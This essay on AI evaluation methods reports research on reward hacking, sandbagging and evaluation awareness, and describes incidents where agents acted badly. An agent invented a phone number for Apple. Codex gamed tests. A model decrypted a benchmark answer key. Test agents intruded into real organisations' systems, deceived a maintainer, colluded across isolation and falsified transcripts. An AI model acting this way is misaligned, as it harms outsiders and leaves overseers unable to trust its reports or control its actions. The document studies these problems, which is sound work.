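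Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation too, but it was neither deployment-like nor especially open-ended, since existing test suites specified much of what the compiler had to do. People disagreed about the result mainly because it was unclear what the project was measuring. Admirers saw months of expert work done in days, while critics noted that the compiler could not handle "hello world", the traditional beginner's program, without extra setup. The result is strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software fit for general use.

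Project Vend fits the criteria more easily. From June 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, managing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. The first version lost money through poor planning, false beliefs and excessive discounts. A second phase, with newer models and several locations, made a profit each week, but Wall Street Journal journalists still talked the agent into giving its stock away. Andon Labs has since given another Claude-based agent a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and the power to hire staff.

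Profit is a simple measure of the shop's success, but it would have been misleading on its own. The second phase was profitable, yet evaluators learned that the agent was still easy to manipulate because real people tried it. The design's weakness is that the result depends on who the customers are. Staff at an AI company may test an agent's limits more than ordinary shoppers would, so a profit or loss in that office is a poor predictor of results in another shop.

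### Publishing an app

The App Store experiment was the first test by CRUX, a project that Kapoor and colleagues set up to run open-world evaluations regularly. They asked for a simple app because they were more interested in whether the agent could handle the bureaucracy of publishing it than in whether it could write code. The agent had to prepare security certificates and screenshots, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and deal with any objections from the reviewers.

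The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a widely available harness for long tasks. It had full control of a virtual Mac and its own accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The main criterion was whether the app appeared in the store. The researchers also counted how often someone had to help. They separated unavoidable help, such as steps that Apple requires a person to take, from help that a better agent would not have needed. They told the agent that it was being tested, partly because they expected it to work this out anyway.

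Setting up the agent took about eight hours of human work and $50. The researchers then did two practice runs, which stopped before contacting Apple, to find faults in the harness. In the real run, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, published its privacy policy and submitted the app for review in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later.

The agent made two errors. First, it could not find login details that the researchers had given it earlier, so it asked for help. A team member suggested reusing the old details, and the agent then found a stored access key and continued. The second error was more troubling because the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form without asking anyone. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers discovered the made-up number only when they reviewed the transcript. They suspect that their instructions contributed, since they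 had told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it.

People intervened five times, but only one intervention, caused by missing login details, counted as avoidable. The other four resulted from Apple's rules or a harness crash.

The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The rest went on checking whether Apple had reached a decision, because the researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Without being prompted, the agent found a cheaper way to check partway through the run and cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400.

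The published app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its screenshot in the store had visible formatting errors. Apple's approval shows that the app met the store's requirements, but it is weak evidence of quality. The reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would respond to a rejection. The experiment was also a borderline case by the criterion of length, since it involved 45 minutes of productive work and ten days of waiting.

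Still, the experiment served its purpose by showing that an agent could get an app through Apple's review with very little help. A spammer would have to pay the setup cost only once. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published the result.

### The limits of open-world evaluations

A single success proves that something is possible but is weak evidence of how often it will happen. An agent that publishes an app in only one of 20 attempts still has a 5% chance of succeeding the first time, so the CRUX result doesn't rule out a success rate that low. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates over many attempts, or per dollar spent, where affordable.

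Small samples also make it hard to compare agents. Suppose one agent succeeds in 80% of attempts and another in 60%, and each gets a single run. The better agent comes out ahead only when it succeeds and the other fails:

0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32

The worse agent has a 12% chance of coming out ahead and a 56% chance of tying. An evaluator who needs to rank models is therefore better off with a benchmark.

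Repeating the experiment would not fully solve the problem, because the conditions change. Apple may alter its review process, and the internet contains more worked examples every year. A later agent might succeed because it is more capable or because someone has posted instructions. Benchmarks keep conditions more stable, but they are hard to repair, because evaluators who fix a faulty task have to rerun the older models to keep the scores comparable. In an open-world evaluation, they can correct faults after a practice run or even during the test.

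Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved by itself. In another experiment that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, researchers asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to train an AI model to work like a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and submitted solutions that exploited loopholes. Claude Code succeeded with human guidance, but reporting only the success would have exaggerated how much it did alone. Evaluators therefore need to record when, why and how they stepped in.

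Open-ended results also need expert judges, who can still miss things. The transcript of a long run can contain hundreds of millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), too many for people or automated tools to be sure of finding everything important. The CRUX team checked on its agent every day but didn't notice the invented phone number until later. It has published its transcripts so that outsiders can look for anything else it missed. Most of the earlier projects in the survey lack at least one such safeguard, and often the only account comes from the people who ran the experiment.

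## Whether open-ended testing weakens the incentive to game

Part of the appeal of open-ended tests is that they seem hard to game. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Developers can train a model on any task that a program can grade.
2. No program can grade an open-ended task.
3. Developers can therefore do well on open-ended tasks only by improving the system.

Kapoor and colleagues accept both premises, at least for open-world evaluations. They recommend these tests as a complement to benchmarks and don't claim that nobody can game them, though readers might easily draw that conclusion from the premises.

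Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because automatic grading isn't the only way to train a model for a task. Developers also train on people's judgements, such as votes from Chatbot Arena. They can even improve their published results without any training, by choosing which results to publish. Open-ended tests would still have a real advantage if preparing a model for them were much harder than preparing it for a benchmark.

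### When practice builds general ability

Practice on one type of task sometimes carries over almost completely to the broader ability, in which case it isn't gaming. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine learning researcher, gives an unusually clear example in *Can You Train a Computer?* (2026). He wanted to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to run computer programs written in SUBLEQ. The language's only instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a different part of the program if the result is zero or less. With enough memory, SUBLEQ can express any computation.

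With his guidance, the coding agent Claude Code trained a small transformer on single steps, most of them from random programs. The transformer then ran about 800 tests of programs such as multiplication and square roots and got more than 99.5% of them right. One correct run took 61 steps, although the training data included no complete run of any program. The training generalized to whole programs because every SUBLEQ program repeats the same kind of step, and the random examples covered that step thoroughly.

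The same experiment shows how practice can fail. At each step the transformer outputs 33 numbers, and only two of them differ from the input. A model that copied its input would get 31 of the 33 right, or 94%, without learning to compute anything. The training therefore weighted errors in the two changing positions 100 times as heavily as other errors.

Few of the abilities that customers pay for follow a single rule that random examples can cover. Training on Chatbot Arena data, for instance, roughly doubled a model's win rate on a related benchmark but helped little elsewhere. Developers can train on any task that a program can grade, but how much of the resulting gain is gaming depends on the task and the grader.

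### Rubrics and model judges as targets

The claim that no program can grade open-ended work is out of date. Developers now write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and have a model check each one. The result serves as the reward in reinforcement learning:

R = Σ(w × g) / Σw

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and g is 1 if the judge accepts that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a medical rubric gives five points for naming two warning signs, three for advising an ambulance and two for mentioning a drug's risks. An answer that names only one warning sign but meets the other criteria should get 0.5. If a careless judge accepts one sign, the answer gets 1.0, and training strengthens the habit of naming only one.

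*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how often a training judge gives credit that other judges would not. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. Three leading models from different companies served as reference judges and played no part in the training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three reference judges rejected.

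| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, then, the model was mostly learning how to satisfy that judge. The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of 53,447 mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer had not stated, and in the rest it accepted a point that was only related to the right one.

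A stronger judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics left things out. After a model was trained with the stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred its new answers, while judges without the rubric preferred its answers from before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The reference judges are also models, but they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

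Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate benchmark. The score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the score of the model trained with the stronger judge rose to 0.316. This is some evidence that training with a good judge carries over to new questions. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so part of the gain may come from learning to satisfy rubrics.

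*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the same pattern using a reference judge that costs 20 times as much as the training judge. The training score keeps rising, while the reference score rises and then falls. The fall means that the answers are getting worse in ways the training judge misses, because a judge that was merely generous would add the same amount to every score. The proposed remedy is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step, much as a secret draw of tasks can discourage a developer from preparing for only a few. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

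Some weaknesses lie in the judge rather than the rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained with rubric-based rewards learn to flatter, praise their own answers and write at length.

Such tricks raise a test score only if the test uses a similar judge. A model that has learned to get high marks from GPT-4o-mini gains no advantage when human experts grade the test, and may do worse. Human grading therefore offers some protection, but evaluators lose it when they replace the experts with a model to save money. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate almost three times as high as the one human graders gave it.

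Automatic grading can also produce real improvement on open-ended work. In *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write several candidate graders and tested each on pairs of answers that were identical except for one deliberate flaw, such as missing content or an unsupported claim. They kept the grader with the highest detection rate on its weakest type of flaw. For example, their method would choose a grader that spots each of three types of flaw 75% of the time over one that spots them 95%, 95% and 50% of the time. The second grader has a higher average, but a model could exploit its weakness on the third type.

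The chosen grader pointed out one weakness in each draft, and the model revised the draft once. In the final evaluation, across six open-ended benchmarks, the revised answers beat the same model's unaided answers 59% of the time for a smaller model and 57% for a larger one, where 50% would mean no difference. The gain is modest, but the grader had no access to reference answers or to the final evaluation. Xu and colleagues warn that a mistaken grader makes answers worse, and that a fixed one becomes outdated as the answers improve.

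### Feedback from day-long tasks

Long, realistic tasks can also give agents feedback. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed group, contains 134 tasks in fields such as science, software, finance and law. Agents get at least 12 hours for each task, and the recorded effort for human experts averages 57 hours. An agent can repeatedly submit its work to a separate judge, which checks the work against hidden cases or private criteria and returns a score, verdict or diagnosis. In many of the office tasks, the agent gets several rounds of criticism, as it might from a client.

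The researchers gave five models three 12-hour runs at every task. Progress on single tasks was erratic, but each model's average followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid / t)^β)

S(t) is the score after t hours, Smax is the level the curve approaches, and tmid is the time the model takes to reach half of Smax. The exponent β sets how steeply the score rises. With Smax = 60, tmid = 3 and β = 1, a model would score 30 after three hours and 48 after twelve. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point.

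S(t) records the best result so far, so it can't fall, and some of the rise may come just from having more attempts. But agents that continued from their earlier work did better than agents that kept starting over, so they were learning something from the feedback. This learning happened within a run and did not change the models themselves.

A developer could use the same scores as training rewards, and ByteDance has published 51 of the tasks along with the software for running them. The tasks provide the necessary feedback, but training on them would be expensive. Ten thousand attempts of 12 hours each would take 120,000 hours of agent time, about three times the total in the EdgeBench study. A maths problem can return a reward within minutes, so open-ended tests make training slower and more expensive, at least until agents work faster or developers build quicker imitations of the tasks.

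### Shortcuts in open-ended work

Agents can also game an open-ended task while they work on it. Before Claude Code trained its working transformer, Papailiopoulos had given Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the same instructions but far less guidance. The agents could train the transformer or set its internal values by hand, but they were not allowed to write SUBLEQ's rules into the program that ran the transformer. To pass the automatic test suite, the transformer needed 99% accuracy on four groups of tests, which ranged from single steps to complete programs.

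Both agents tried ordinary training first and failed. Codex then kept its transformer but added conventional code around it that fetched the relevant numbers, rounded the results and decided when to jump. Each addition looked like a reasonable aid to training, but together the additions did most of the computing. This version passed the test suite.

Claude Code switched to setting the values by hand, which the instructions allowed. But its first version did the subtraction in ordinary Python code and used a non-standard design. When Papailiopoulos asked if this was a real transformer, Claude Code replied that it wasn't and built one that passed every test.

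An expert who asked the right questions could distinguish Codex's version from a genuine solution, but the automatic tests could not. When he asked Codex to list its shortcuts, it did, and the list was longer than he had expected. Models in the UK institute's cybersecurity tests were often less candid about their own cheating. Telling Codex to stop taking shortcuts did not work. Papailiopoulos calls the comparison between the agents confounded, because Codex attempted a harder version of the problem and Claude Code got better advice. The experiment is still evidence that an agent can game an open-ended assignment that has an automatic acceptance test.

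Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, provide much more data on how often agents do this. The company Mercor published the benchmark in November 2026. It has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or locating a sequence of earthquakes, and agents have between 4 and 18 hours for each. An agent can usually test its work on a set of provided cases, but a separate grader then scores it on hidden ones. There is no pass mark. The score measures progress from a starting solution towards an estimate of what is achievable:

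score = (r − b) / (c − b)

Here r is the raw result, b is the result of the starting solution, and c is the estimated ceiling. Scores below 0 are raised to 0 and those above 1 are lowered to 1. OWE-Bench has fixed tasks and graders, like an ordinary benchmark. It is open-ended only in that the agent must decide what to test and when its work is good enough.

Cole and colleagues took unusual care to prevent gaming. Before accepting a task, they told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the engineering, and in some trials gave them the grader's source code. The grader runs offline, away from the agent's workspace, with its own clean copy of the checking code. Cole and colleagues avoided model judges, citing studies in which such judges favoured their own outputs, missed errors in code and changed their verdicts because of inserted text.

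They then audited all 2,912 runs, eight by each of 14 models on every task. Model reviewers read each transcript, and people checked every run counted as an exploit attempt. A run counted if the agent's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the intended work, even if the attempt failed or the agent later undid the change. There were 38 such runs, or 1.3%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3%.

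No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to reconstruct hidden answers by guessing the random seeds used to generate them. In ten runs, agents on a design task returned copies of published example parts instead of building a general converter from drawings. The copies earned little because the designers had set the scale's zero at the score such a copy would get. In all, eight exploits earned some reward. Setting those scores to zero lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points and did not change the ranking.

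The benchmark's own designers carried out this audit and left out 11 borderline cases. But they released the transcripts and audit data, so others can check their decisions.

Agents cheat far more often in CheatBench than in OWE-Bench. Grok 4.7 cheated in 77.9% of CheatBench cases, but in no more than five of its 208 OWE-Bench runs. One likely reason is that OWE-Bench, unlike several CheatBench tasks, gives partial credit for honest work and keeps the answers inaccessible to agents.

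Cheating mattered much less on OWE-Bench than overfitting to the visible cases. On the 21 tasks where the researchers could compare scores, solutions scored 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones. Two of these tasks deliberately use hidden cases from an entirely different setting, and without them the gap is 12 points. In one task, Sol was supposed to speed up a programming language but instead sped up the practice programs. Gemini 4 Argon's gap was 35 points, and scoring only the visible cases would have moved it from eighth place to fifth.

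The hidden cases and the isolated grader, not the open-endedness of the tasks, kept this inflation out of the published scores. An ordinary agent benchmark could use both safeguards.

### Demonstrations and what developers publish

Open-world evaluations avoid fixed graders more fully, but their results can still mislead, because developers can train for a task once a demonstration has made it famous. Since Anthropic's Claude agents wrote a C compiler, developers know that people may ask the next model to do the same. A developer could train its model to write compilers for other languages, using existing test suites as graders, and then present the model's C compiler as evidence of general software engineering skill. Outsiders could hardly tell, because they rarely see training data. Preparing a model to run a shop would be harder, because the task depends on how customers behave.

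Developers can also publish only their successes, so readers don't see the failures. A company that attempts ten demonstrations, each with a 20% chance of success, has an 89% chance of at least one success to publish. A benchmark score at least reflects the items the model got wrong.

It is unclear how common this is, but outsiders often have only the experimenters' own account to rely on. In one case that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, an OpenAI employee reported that Codex had worked alone for 25 hours and written 35,000 lines of code for a design tool. The employee described how the agent planned and checked its work but did not analyse the finished product's limitations. But Anthropic published the losses of its office shop and let the public watch its model get stuck in a video game.

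If a product is public, outsiders can correct a flattering account of it. A Cloudflare engineer used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, and reported that the new version covered 94% of the original's functions and cost about $1,100. Other programmers then found security weaknesses and pointed out that the project had relied heavily on existing software and tests.

Agents with internet access may also find answers online, which isn't always gaming in an open-world evaluation. An agent that follows a published guide to Apple's review process still gets the app published, which is what its user wants. The result is misleading if the evaluator presents it as evidence that the agent can handle an unfamiliar bureaucracy.

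Cole and colleagues tested how much internet access helps when nobody has published a solution. Five models did every OWE-Bench task with and without a search tool limited to web pages from before the benchmark's release. Search changed the average score by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, indistinguishable from zero. The agents seldom searched, so the researchers told two models to start five of the tasks by researching earlier work. Nearly every run then included a search, but the scores matched those of runs without web access. Looking up answers therefore seems to be a minor problem for new and difficult tasks, but it could become a serious one once people publish solutions.

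### Motive, opportunity and the risk of detection

Whether a developer games a test depends on what it stands to gain, how easily it can do so and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose successful gaming is worth G to the developer, costs C to prepare and leads to a loss of L if someone exposes it, which happens with probability p. Gaming then pays on average if:

(1 − p) × G − p × L − C > 0

To deter it, the probability of detection has to be at least:

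(G − C) / (G + L)

With invented values of C = 1 and L = 30, a detection risk of about 11% is enough to deter gaming worth 5, but deterring gaming worth 50 takes a risk of about 61%.

Open-ended tests can be harder to game, because long and unfamiliar tasks take a lot of effort to prepare for. They can also make gaming more likely to be detected if experts study the transcripts. At present, developers also gain fairly little from gaming these tests, since they can hardly use one or two runs to claim a lead over a rival. A striking demonstration doesn't raise a product's position on a leaderboard, though it still brings publicity.

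Some of the apparent resistance to gaming therefore comes from low stakes, and would disappear if these tests were used for certification. If customers or regulators required a certificate, passing could be worth a great deal, especially to a developer whose system fell just short. The certifier would also have to tell applicants what it required, which would make the test easier to prepare for. Heavier penalties could in principle offset these effects. If gaming were worth 50, an 11% risk of detection would deter it only if a developer that was caught lost about 380 instead of 30.

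This calculation doesn't apply to the models, which gain nothing from a leaderboard or a certificate. Their tendency to take shortcuts probably comes from training. Cole and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that models fit their work to the visible cases because training rewarded them for passing tests they could see. If so, low stakes don't prevent this kind of gaming. Codex took its shortcuts in a researcher's side project where nothing depended on the result. Evaluators have to limit the model's opportunities to game and examine what it did.

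### How defenders reply

Defenders of open-ended tests can answer that evaluators should set a new task each time. This stops developers from rehearsing a famous demonstration, but, as with renewing a benchmark, developers can still train for the general type of task, and results become harder to compare. Good new tasks are also scarce. OWE-Bench kept only 26 of the about 400 candidates that passed its automated checks.

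Published transcripts are another safeguard, but a transcript of a successful run is also a worked solution that later agents can find and developers can train on. Cole and colleagues put a distinctive string of characters in every file they released so that developers can filter the files out of their training data, though developers have to choose to do this. Waiting to publish until the evaluator no longer needs the task would avoid the problem but delay outside checks.

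Independent evaluators are the best remedy for selective publication, provided they announce each experiment in advance and publish every result. They still need access to the models. Kapoor and colleagues call on developers to let outside evaluators test models before release and to protect them legally when their tests would otherwise break the terms of service. Both depend on the developer's cooperation, which can come with conditions. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval before it could publish its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol.

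## How realistic a test can safely be

Evaluators use deployment-like tests to learn how a model will behave in real use, but a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result. Realistic tasks, working tools and internet access can make a test harder to recognise, but they also give an agent the means to harm people outside the test. In 2026, agents in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI all took harmful action against outsiders.

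### Ability and conduct

Evaluation awareness usually matters less when a test measures ability than when it measures conduct. Kapoor and colleagues argue that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can publish one, whether or not it knew it was being tested. But a model that refuses a harmful request in a test may comply with the same request from a real user.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the test conversations, evaluators will measure this rate of misconduct:

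0.1 × 2% = 0.2%

That is a tenth of the true rate, and a larger test would only give the same wrong figure with a smaller margin of error. Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may misbehave because it has concluded that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

The evidence on how often awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior is mixed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioral tests on current models. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, review experiments that artificially altered models' awareness. In some, behavior shifted, though not always in the same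 direction. In another, on openly available reasoning models, adding or removing remarks about a test had at most a small effect on the answers.

When a model often recognises that it is being tested, the result is hard to rely on, though it may still be correct. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's conduct because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

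Awareness of being tested also matters for tests of ability if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so to avoid restrictions on a dangerous skill. A failure would then no longer be evidence that the model lacks the ability. A success would still show the ability, but it can mislead if the model recognised the test and used that knowledge to find the answers.

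### A model that identified its benchmark

This happened in early 2026 with BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's post *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* reports 11 cases in which the model took an answer from benchmark material. In most of these cases, the model came across the answers in papers or blog posts.

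In two cases, the model began with a normal search but inferred from the question's unusual structure that it might be in a test. It worked out which benchmark the question came from, found the public code and decrypted the answer key. The Decoder reports that the model decrypted all 1,266 answers. Encryption can keep answers out of training data collected from the web, but if the key is also public, it offers little protection against an agent that can run code.

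Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran the 11 questions, and the model still answered eight correctly. Its score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic could make this correction because it had the transcripts and a clear standard for a correct answer. Evaluators can't correct a conduct test this way, because good behaviour looks the same in a transcript whether or not the model was behaving well for the evaluator's benefit.

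### How evaluators measure awareness

The simplest way to measure test awareness is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Developers often report the rate of such remarks in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lower rate doesn't show that awareness has fallen. Donnelly and colleagues cite the British institute's figures for two versions of Claude Opus. The rate of spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% for version 4.5 to 2.3% for version 4.6, but when the institute asked the models after the interaction, the share of tests they identified rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

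Evaluators can also show a model a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and ask it to tell them apart. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. They report each model's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors.

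Li and colleagues treat such scores as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. The limit holds only if the model answers honestly and the evaluator asks the right questions. Using one fixed set of questions for every model, instead of the best set for each, lowered AUROC by up to 0.08. A ranking of models by awareness can also depend on which models the real transcripts come from, because all the models judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than conversations with other models.

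A third method changes the cues and compares the model's behaviour. In the CheatBench chess test, for example, GPT-6 Astra cheated far less often once the instructions no longer described the task as a measure of its ability. Such a comparison shows that the wording matters, but not why. The change may have made the model less likely to treat the task as a test, or it may only have reduced the pressure to beat a chess program.

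Researchers would like to use a model's internal activity to detect whether it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that test prompts could be distinguished from deployment prompts by internal activity in all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. But the difference may reflect only the form of the prompts, and it doesn't establish that a model recognised a particular test.

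To check such methods, Donnelly and colleagues needed a model that visibly signaled when it recognized a test. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. On MMLU, it put the sign in 99.7% of its answers but mentioned test questions in only 17% of its reasoning traces. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity using three families of methods, none of which consistently did better than chance.

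The trained model is artificial, and it reacted mainly to exam-like questions. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it used the sign in 5.0% of answers, but in 94.3% when the instructions said it was being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case because the cues were conspicuous. The methods' failure here suggests they would also struggle with subtler recognition in commercial models, whose internal activity outsiders usually can't see.

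### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can avoid many of the features that reveal a test by starting from real conversations. OpenAI published a first version of this approach, called production evaluations, in December 2025. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a larger version. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misconduct. The share of replies with misconduct is a forecast of how often it will occur after release, which OpenAI can later compare with the actual rate.

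The researchers used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness that it was being tested. Separate copies of the model classified each transcript as a test or real use. One automated monitor checked the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a conduct test, and another checked for any reasoning about how it was being overseen.

| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | States that it is in a conduct test | Reasons about oversight |
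|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Replayed conversations were close to real use by all three measures. The zeros for SWE-bench and AIME are unsurprising, because neither is a test of conduct. The copies that classified the transcripts relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Their AUROC would be about 0.97, higher than any score in EvalDetectBench, probably because OpenAI's tests looked less like its users' conversations.

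Replay also predicted changes in model behavior better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Over three model releases, 13 rates of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the difficult prompts predicted seven. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better overall than assuming that each kind of misconduct would remain as common as before. Its worst error was predicting that the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 35.2. The largest errors came mainly from differences between OpenAI's test software and the live product, which may be fixable.

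A more basic limitation is that replaying old conversations can miss rare disasters. A replay of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked.

### Simulated tools and real ones

Replay is harder for agents because their actions depend on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues write that evaluators usually can't recreate them exactly, but an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm evaluators are trying to predict.

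Their solution is to have another model imitate the tools. They tried it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of online services. A GPT-5.4 judge then saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. Without these aids, the judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all of them, that rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. A more capable model might still notice the difference, especially if it took a very different path from the original session.

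To test whether an agent can deal with real institutions, evaluators have to use real services. Kapoor and colleagues did this in their App Store experiment and told the agent it was being evaluated. They consider hiding an evaluation from leading models "increasingly a lost cause", and future agents could find the project's published plans online. Telling the agent also let them explain which requests for help would count against it. They feared it would otherwise avoid asking for help even when it should.

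This was a sensible choice for measuring ability, but it makes the agent's behavior harder to interpret. The agent invented a phone number instead of asking for one, and it is unclear whether it would have done the same for an ordinary customer, who wouldn't count its requests for help.

Tests with real tools can also affect people who never agreed to take part. Kapoor and colleagues mention that agents in AI Village, a project that gives agents open-ended goals on the internet, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Agents in cybersecurity tests can do much more damage.

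### When tests reached outsiders

The British institute AISI allowed internet access in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 so that agents could download the tools they needed. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who rejected the code.

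The institute has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. In some runs, an error in the instructions had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means, but other agents acted the same way with correct instructions. The institute can't yet tell when the agents understood that their targets were real.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left it connected. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

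The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four of its runs but carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data.
- Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The harmful software it published ran on 15 real systems.
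- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases. But the cases do show that it can also be dangerous for a model to mistake real use for a test. Mythos 5 might have stopped if it had not believed its actions were harmless.

OpenAI had tried to block all internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models got around the controls during cybersecurity tests and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour.

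METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, though they recognised it was outside their task. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's grader worked, apparently because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built such a check.

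The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined. Evaluators who rely on transcripts to find out how an agent earned its score could therefore be misled. METR's account is also limited, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from it and the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### Isolation, realism and privacy

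Stricter isolation would have prevented the actions in the British test and the breaches in Anthropic's. But an agent without working websites or other people to interact with has more reason to suspect a test, so its good behavior there is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Evaluators can imitate these convincingly, but that makes it harder for a model to notice when it has reached something real. As Anthropic points out, cybersecurity tests commonly include realistic details, so looking real isn't clear evidence that a target is real.

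Clear limits in the instructions could help. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had said which systems were part of the test. The British institute had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, because it hadn't thought this necessary. But such rules, like warnings against cheating, make a test less informative about how a model behaves in ordinary use.

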